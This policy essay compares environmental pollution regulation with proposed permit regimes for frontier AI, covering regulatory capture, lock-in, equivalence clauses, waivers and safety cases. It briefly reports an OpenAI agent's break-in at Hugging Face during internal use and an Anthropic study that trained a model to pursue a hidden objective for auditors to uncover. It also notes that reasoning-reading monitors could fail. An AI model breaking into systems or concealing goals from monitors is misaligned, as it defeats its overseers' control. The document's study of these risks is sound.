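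Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's complete findings. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, cites testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model. The campaign still sees warning signs that the nonprofit may not be supervising the company as independently as it should.

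Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Working inside a company gives an examiner better information but also more reasons to be agreeable. Even bank supervisors, who have legal powers, can become deferential. A 2009 review by David Beim, a finance professor, found that staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had been too reluctant to challenge the banks they supervised.

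This matters more in AI because so much depends on judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. If readers can't see the evidence, they have to trust the evaluator's opinion, and other developers can't build a standard on that opinion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or refute, which would at least clarify what each side was asserting.

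### Which safeguards have worked

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) argues that regulation can be worth keeping despite industry influence. It distinguishes strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the rule, from weak capture, which reduces the rule's benefits but leaves it worth having. It also argues that a regulator's friendliness with industry is not enough to prove capture. A critic should show what the public interest required, how the rule departed from it, and that the industry's efforts caused the departure.

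By that test, the 1979 rule was probably weak capture at most. It cost more than it had to, but it cut pollution from new plants and helped make scrubbers reliable. Greenpeace's headcount shows that the coal industry had an opportunity to weaken the European limits, but the test requires more than that.

Public funding has one of the better records for producing independent evidence. The EPA's prototype scrubbers in Kentucky gave it operating data that came from neither the technology's opponents nor the companies selling it. The AI Security Institute similarly tests models for the British government, but developers give it access voluntarily. A permit authority could make that access a condition of applying.

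Open data has helped too, mostly by exposing industry's influence. The Environmental Defense Fund could describe the late meetings on the 1979 rule because the EPA kept a public file of them, and Unearthed could draw on the ministry's minutes. Neither disclosure reversed a decision. An AI authority would have to withhold some information because details of a safeguard may help attackers. But it could still see the unredacted evidence, which the Commons committee could not, and publish enough about each technique for other developers to judge whether it would work for them.

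Rival suppliers ended the carmakers' delay over smog devices, as described earlier, but AI has few such suppliers. Competing developers could partly fill that role. If one applicant complains that classifiers are too expensive, the authority can point to Anthropic's cheap design. This works best for techniques that a competitor has already measured and published.

Courts have been slower but sometimes effective, as in the cement and wastewater cases. The judges in those cases examined the EPA's reasons and data without having to decide whether anyone had captured the agency. Courts can do little if the record contains only the industry's evidence, because a decision that follows the record will look reasonable.

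Evidence is mixed on whether officials are more lenient toward industries they later work for. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who went on to defend companies had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness advertised their skill. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and ARI would restrict moves between examiners and the companies they examine. A long ban on such moves would make hiring especially hard in AI, where the authority would recruit from a small group of people who could earn far more at a developer. If they could never go back, many would not join, and the authority would depend even more on what permit applicants told it.

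## How a mandate can freeze methods, and designs that try to prevent it

Even an authority that nobody has captured can hold research back, through what economists call lock-in. Suppose it approves one kind of monitor for AI agents. Developers install that monitor, get their permits and stop looking for a better one, because switching would mean another argument with the authority and might delay a release.

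The law professors Ackerman and Stewart made the best-known case against technology-based standards in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), and restated it in 1988. They accepted that such standards spread established controls, but thought the standards gave firms little reason to develop better ones and might even discourage it. A new product or process has to get through long regulatory and legal proceedings, while the owners of existing ones can use the same proceedings to delay or weaken requirements. Ackerman and Stewart wanted market incentives instead.

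Ackerman and Stewart's figures mostly concern cost. Of the twelve air pollution studies they counted, seven found that traditional regulation cost more than four times as much as the cheapest solution. That is a serious criticism, but as they acknowledged, the studies used static models, so the studies did not measure lost inventions. The Environmental Law Institute, a research group, also concluded that standards based on "available" or "feasible" controls strongly discourage innovation.

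Wagner (2000), in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, answered such critics by arguing that agencies can write and enforce these standards more easily than the alternatives, and that the standards can reward firms for pioneering new technologies. Driesen (2003), in *Does Emissions Trading Encourage Innovation?*, questioned whether trading encourages innovation any better. A firm with unusually high pollution-control costs has the most to gain from a new method, but under trading it can buy other firms' reductions instead.

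Some AI safety writers fear that lock-in would do the most harm when good methods matter most. They expect the methods officials require to be at least six months out of date in an emergency and years out of date otherwise. If every large training run needs approval, a developer can't try a new safety technique at that scale until the authority agrees, even though a regulator is unlikely to ban one on purpose. Uncertainty about the permit may also lead developers to choose more familiar engineering, because they can tolerate only so much risk in one project.

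The objection that a mandate can freeze methods is stronger against a required procedure than against a minimum level of performance. A developer can always do better than a limit on breaches, however old the limit is. But if the authority prescribes a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning, and the next generation of models stops writing its reasoning down, the developer may have to keep using a safeguard that no longer works.

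### How much pollution rules dictate

Malloy (2010), in *The Social Construction of Regulation*, examined 83 national pollution rules for new plants that the EPA issued between 1977 and 2000. In 93% of them, the agency set an emission limit and let plants meet it with any technology. The other six required a particular technology, in each case because the EPA had found a limit infeasible.

Firms may still choose the technology that the EPA had in mind when it set the limit. Malloy found no good data on how often they do, although many legal scholars treat it as a fact. Firms may do this because they fear penalties if an unfamiliar method misses the limit, or because permit writers are reluctant to approve one. Consultants may also recommend what they know, managers may resist change, or the EPA may have picked the best method. More flexible rules would do little about these last three reasons.

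Fear of penalties can keep a firm from trying a cheaper control. Suppose an approved control costs 100 and always works, while a new one costs 80 but has a one in ten chance of failing. If it fails, the firm must also buy the approved control and pay a penalty of 150. The new control's expected cost is 80 + 0.1 × (100 + 150) = 105, so the firm buys the approved one. Without the penalty, the expected cost would be 90 and the firm would try the new control. For an AI developer, the largest penalty would probably be a delayed release, which could cost far more than the safeguard.

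### Clauses that accept an equivalent method

When the EPA does require a particular design or practice, it usually lets a plant use an alternative that works equally well. Under one clause in the Code of Federal Regulations, the applicant must collect and verify test data on the alternative. The EPA then compares the results with those of the required method and can attach conditions to its approval.

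Malloy found only one request under these clauses in the two air programmes he studied. It concerned seals for petroleum storage tanks, and the EPA denied it in 1982. Few firms needed the clauses, because most rules already left the choice of technology open, so the low number is weak evidence that the clauses failed. The EPA has since approved some requests, including several in 2015 for flares at chemical plants.

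A newer programme has attracted far more applicants. Oil and gas companies must regularly check their sites for methane leaks, and the EPA lets them use approved advanced detection methods instead of the standard inspections. The EPA's *Oil and Gas Alternative Test Methods* lists 16 approvals between January and October 2025, covering methods such as laser cameras, aerial surveys and networks of fixed sensors.

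The programme's design probably explains much of the difference. Technology suppliers can apply themselves, so they don't need an oil company to do it for them. Methods are compared by the size of leak they can detect, in kilograms per hour, and an operator can use a less sensitive method if it checks more often. Applicants must also show that their method will work across the range of field conditions it will meet, according to guidance from EPA (2026). The list shows that suppliers will use an equivalence clause when it is clear what they have to prove. It does not show that the programme caused any inventions, since several of the suppliers were already in business.

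This approach could work well for AI evaluations. An authority could plant known faults in models and approve any test that found enough of them. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only query the model, not see its internal workings or training data. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself, so approval would be weaker evidence than a methane detector's score. But an outside group could get its test approved without first persuading a developer to adopt it.

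### Waivers for methods that might fail

An equivalence clause doesn't help a method that nobody has proved yet. In 1977 Congress therefore added innovation waivers to the Clean Air Act, which gave firms extra time to get a new control working. A new plant could have up to seven years from the date of the waiver or four from the start of operation, whichever ended first. If the control failed, the plant could have up to three more years to install a conventional one without penalty. Existing plants could get up to five years but no such grace period.

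Few firms applied for them. *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) reports that by January 1980 the EPA had approved none of the five applications from new plants and one of about 18 from existing plants. Firms that had applied were reluctant to apply again.

The criteria were part of the problem. An applicant had to show that its technology had not been "adequately demonstrated" but would "operate effectively", and the EPA gave no guidance on how much proof was too little or too much. The agency had also put its enforcement division in charge. Officials there worried that firms would use the waivers to delay compliance, so they interpreted the criteria narrowly and did little to publicise the programme.

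The Homer City power plant in Pennsylvania shows how slow the approval process was and what it could achieve. In November 1977 the plant's owner applied to clean its coal by a new multi-stage method instead of installing a scrubber. The EPA took several years to decide that the method was innovative. Emissions fell from more than 3.0 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu to 1.4, slightly above the limit of 1.2. The EPA imposed no penalty because the company had made a good-faith effort and the method had other advantages, such as using less energy overall. Ashford and colleagues recommend this "fail-soft" approach, combined with close monitoring to prevent abuse.

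The EPA created a similar waiver for BACT permits in 1980. In 1996, it admitted that the waiver had not been widely used and proposed a replacement. Each permit would have defined a "marginal" failure and a "gross" failure in advance. After a marginal failure, the authority could let the plant keep the new control at its actual emission level or require a conventional one. The gross-failure level would have been a hard limit throughout the trial. If the experiment failed, the plant would have had to meet only the BACT level that applied when it got its permit, even if better controls had appeared since. These were sensible ideas, but the regulations still contain the old waiver.

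In 1984, Congress created an experimental permit for hazardous waste. The applicant doesn't have to prove in advance that its process works, but the EPA allows only as much waste as the test needs, reviews the permit every year for at most four years, and can stop the work at any time. Because the agency is involved from the start, a firm is less likely to spend heavily on a process the agency will later reject.

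An AI authority could copy the experimental permit by letting a developer try a new safeguard with a few hundred vetted users and no internet access. For classifiers and monitors, it could often avoid a waiver by having the developer run the new safeguard alongside the old one until the results were clear. Running both is harder with a new training method, because the developer has to choose how to train the model before anyone can test it. The limits on the experiment would also matter more than they did at Homer City, because a single failure could be catastrophic.

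### Old power plants and older models

Regulators tend to be stricter with new plants than with old ones, because strict rules for new plants don't shut down existing ones. Exempting old plants from new rules, known as grandfathering, gives owners a reason to keep the old plants running.

Strict rules for new plants can make pollution worse for years if they lead owners to keep old plants longer. For example, say an old plant emits 10 units a year. Under a lenient rule, the owner replaces it now with one that emits 3. Under a strict rule, the new plant would emit only 1, but it would cost so much more that the owner waits three years. Total pollution is higher under the strict rule for the first thirteen and a half years.

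Stavins (2006) reviewed rules of this kind and concluded that they slow the replacement of equipment and raise the cost of reducing pollution. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) estimated that the rules had raised the average age of American utilities' generating equipment by about three years, but did not find that this had significantly increased sulphur dioxide emissions. List, Millimet and McHone (2004) found that the permit rules discouraged owners in New York State from modifying existing plants and did little to hasten the closure of dirty ones.

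American law tries to limit the exemption for old plants by requiring a permit when an owner modifies a plant in a way that raises emissions, but it exempts routine maintenance. Owners could rebuild an old plant piece by piece and call it maintenance. Nash and Revesz (2007) were concerned that a generous reading of the maintenance exemption would let old plants escape modern controls indefinitely. In 2003 the EPA issued a rule that would have treated many replacements costing up to 20% of a unit's value as routine, but the D.C. Circuit struck it down in 2006.

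AI developers would have less reason to keep old models in service than power companies have to keep old plants. A power station can sell the same electricity for fifty years, but customers soon leave a model that falls behind its competitors. An older model is also usually less capable and therefore less dangerous, so keeping it in service might do little harm. The greater risk is that a developer would keep improving an exempt model through further training or better tools and claim it was still the same model.

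The authority would need a rule for when an update counts as a new model. In 2025 the European Commission suggested such a rule for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. A company generally takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The threshold is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, because a fairly short period of extra training can greatly change how a model behaves. A permit could instead require new tests whenever an update improved the model's hacking or research ability by a stated amount.

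Developers could also avoid a release permit by using a model only inside the company. This would be more attractive for AI than for electricity, because an unreleased model can still do valuable work, including research on its successor. Internal use can still be dangerous, as the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face showed. A permit that applied only to public release could therefore lead developers to keep their most capable models internal, where outsiders see less of them. The authority could prevent this by requiring a permit for any extensive use, internal or external, of a model above a certain capability.

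An American construction permit normally sets a plant's BACT limit once, and that limit stays in place unless the owner modifies the plant. Europe's rules apply to existing plants as well as new ones. Periodic renewal is the obvious remedy for grandfathering, but it only helps if the requirements have changed since the last permit, and for American water permits they often haven't.

AI permits could be renewed about every six months, because developers can replace classifiers and monitors without rebuilding the model. New training methods would have to wait for the next model, unless the current one was so unsafe that the authority withdrew its permit. Frequent renewals would be a lot of work for a small authority, so it might renew permits automatically when nothing important had changed.

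### Methods that their owners keep secret

A better method can't spread if its owner refuses to share it. Ashford and colleagues suggest requiring any firm that gets an innovation waiver to make its technology commercially available afterwards. That seems fair, because the public has accepted some extra risk to help the firm develop it. But the requirement wouldn't cover methods that firms develop without a waiver.

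The Clean Air Act has a broader remedy for patented methods. If a firm needs a patent to comply and has no reasonable alternative, the EPA can ask the Attorney General to seek a compulsory licence. If the Attorney General also finds that withholding the patent may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly, a federal court can order the owner to license it on reasonable terms. The provision covers national standards for new plants, toxic air pollutants and car emissions, but doesn't mention the case-by-case BACT and LAER permits. No court appears to have ordered a licence under it. Owners may have licensed their patents voluntarily to avoid an order, but that would be hard to detect.

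Patents would matter less for AI safety methods, which are often a mixture of code, data and practical experience. A patent describes the invention publicly, but a company may never have written down how its safety method works, so it could comply with a simple disclosure order and still leave its rivals unable to use the method. An authority would therefore need powers to demand documentation and some hours of engineers' time, set a fee, and restrict how recipients use the information. It would also have to separate the safety method from the rest of the training process, which the developer would want to protect.

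American pesticide law is a partial precedent for sharing safety methods. Companies must submit expensive safety studies to register a product. After a period of exclusive use, later applicants can rely on those studies if they offer to pay, and an arbitrator sets the amount if the companies can't agree. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such data can be property protected by the Constitution, but that a company which submits data knowing the terms can't complain when the government follows them. Congress could similarly set the terms for sharing safety methods before developers applied for permits. The precedent is only partial because a later pesticide applicant can benefit from a study without learning how to repeat it.

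Forced sharing can also reduce the reward for invention, as the carmakers' royalty-free agreement seems to have done. But some evidence from the telephone industry suggests it can encourage invention too. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made the Bell telephone company license its existing patents royalty-free. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but not in telephone equipment, where Bell continued to shut out competitors. Sharing a safety method may therefore do little for research if the recipients can't use frontier models to build on it.

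### Going beyond the present best

None of these remedies requires anyone to do better than the best current method. An authority could announce a stricter requirement years ahead, as Congress did for cars in 1970. Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in the late 1990s, does this less drastically. For each type of product, such as air conditioners, the government starts with the most efficient model on the market, allows for likely technical progress, and sets a target. The average efficiency of each manufacturer's sales must meet that target several years later. Air conditioners became about two-thirds more efficient between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the government had expected. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, since efficient appliances save their owners money.

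For AI, the authority could announce in 2027 that high-risk breaches must fall from 0.01 to 0.001 per thousand queries by 2029. Developers would have time to work towards the target, and outside suppliers would know to expect a market. The authority could not set an equivalent target for misalignment until there was a way to measure misalignment.

Prizes have the advantage that nobody loses a permit if the problem turns out to be too hard. In the early 1990s a group of American utilities offered about $30 million for a refrigerator that used much less electricity than the law allowed and contained no CFCs. Whirlpool won and built it. But the utilities paid as the refrigerators sold, and sales were so disappointing that Whirlpool ended the programme early. The prize led to a better refrigerator but couldn't make people buy it, as a mandate could have.

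The organisers could measure how much electricity a refrigerator used, but success in alignment research is harder to measure. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to get a model to report what it knows, even when a false report would look better to its trainers. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, mostly for ideas that judges thought showed promise or raised new difficulties. None of the proposals solved the problem. When success is hard to recognise, a prize works more like a research grant, and the judges' expertise matters more than the amount of money.

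A public test site, like the EPA's in Kentucky, could support either approach, because its results would show the authority when a stricter requirement had become realistic.

A 2024 revision of the European Union's industrial emissions directive (Directive 2024/1785) combines several of these ideas. A plant testing an emerging technique can now exceed its normal limits for up to 30 months, instead of nine. If the new conclusions for its industry include emission levels for an emerging technique, an authority can give a plant six years to comply instead of the usual four, provided the plant meets those stricter levels at the end. Plants that rebuild their processes more fundamentally can get up to eight years. The revision also created a centre in Seville that collects evidence on new techniques and assesses how mature they are.

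The six-year option seems the most useful idea for AI because it offers more time in exchange for a better result. A developer might get an extra year to meet a new breach limit if it promised to beat the limit by a wide margin with an unproven method. The authority would have to restrict who could use the model in the meantime. Member states had until July 2026 to put the revision into national law, so there is hardly any evidence yet on how plants will respond.

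### Leaving the method to the developer

A safety case avoids much of the lock-in problem because the developer chooses the method and must show that the result is acceptably safe. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The official inquiry recommended that operators make a case for each installation rather than rely mainly on detailed rules.

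The approach gives developers a reason to invent new methods when current ones can't support a convincing argument. But this depends on a regulator that can recognise a bad argument. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. They had also left many of the hazards they did identify unresolved.

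Safety cases are also worse than permits at spreading methods. A developer can make a good safety case in a confidential document, and its competitors may never learn what methods it used. Britain's safety regulator partly solves this by expecting companies to start from established good practice, whatever else they argue. An AI authority could similarly require the best available classifier and a safety case for the remaining risk.

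*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different way to avoid fixing methods too early. A regulator would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier models safe and secure, and make them more specific as knowledge improved. Some requirements could be specific from the start. The regulator and outside experts would closely oversee how developers applied the principles.

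Their example of a specific rule is that developers must fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers. If a regulator had adopted that rule in 2023, developers might have had to keep using the technique after they found something better. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking.

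| Problem | Best-technique permit | Safety case | Principles that become rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Serious for required procedures, milder for numerical limits | Limited, though reviewers may prefer familiar arguments | Limited at first, but grows as rules accumulate |
| Old models | Needs regular renewal | Needs regular updates to the case | A general duty can cover old and new models from the start |
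| Secrecy | The authority can require others to match a method, but may need powers to make the owner share it | A method can stay in a confidential file | Overseers can see good practice and turn it into a rule |
| Going beyond the present best | Needs future targets or outside funding | Strong pressure if the authority rejects weak cases | Depends on how strictly the regulator reads the principle |

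Regulating by principles can also be too lenient on companies. Britain's financial regulator relied heavily on principles before the 2008 banking crisis, and its chief executive conceded in 2009 that the approach doesn't work with people who have no principles. Schuett and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, since they assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest and want regulators to build expertise urgently.

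They list seven assumptions behind their proposal and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. They assume, for example, that many safety practices are still at an early stage, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. By December 2026, safety practices had matured more for some hazards than for others. A regulator could already write a specific limit for classifiers against biological weapons, but a detailed rule about controlling a misaligned agent could soon be out of date.
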